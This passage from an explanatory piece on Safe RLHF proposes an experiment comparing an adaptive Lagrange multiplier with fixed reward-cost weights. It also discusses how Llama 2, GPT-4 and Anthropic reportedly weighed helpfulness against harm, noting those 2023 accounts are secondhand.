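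For a stronger test, researchers could start with an adaptive run and record the value where λ settles. They would then train models with fixed weights at that value and at closely spaced values on either side, using the same KL penalty, data and number of steps. They would repeat the runs at each weight and use human judges to compare the best fixed weight with the adaptive run. If the two match, the multiplier's benefit is that it finds a good weight in fewer training runs. If the adaptive run still does better, the way λ changes during training must matter.

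Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as a commercial example of combining several preference models with hand-set weights between reward and cost, and argue that adjusting these weights manually makes the approach slow to adapt to new uses. They also note that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and an Anthropic paper describe using adversarial prompts during RLHF to reduce harm. Such prompts are part of the training data, and a developer could use them with either a fixed weight or a multiplier. These descriptions date from 2023 and come secondhand from researchers proposing an alternative, so they are a poor guide to how developers balance helpfulness and safety in current models.
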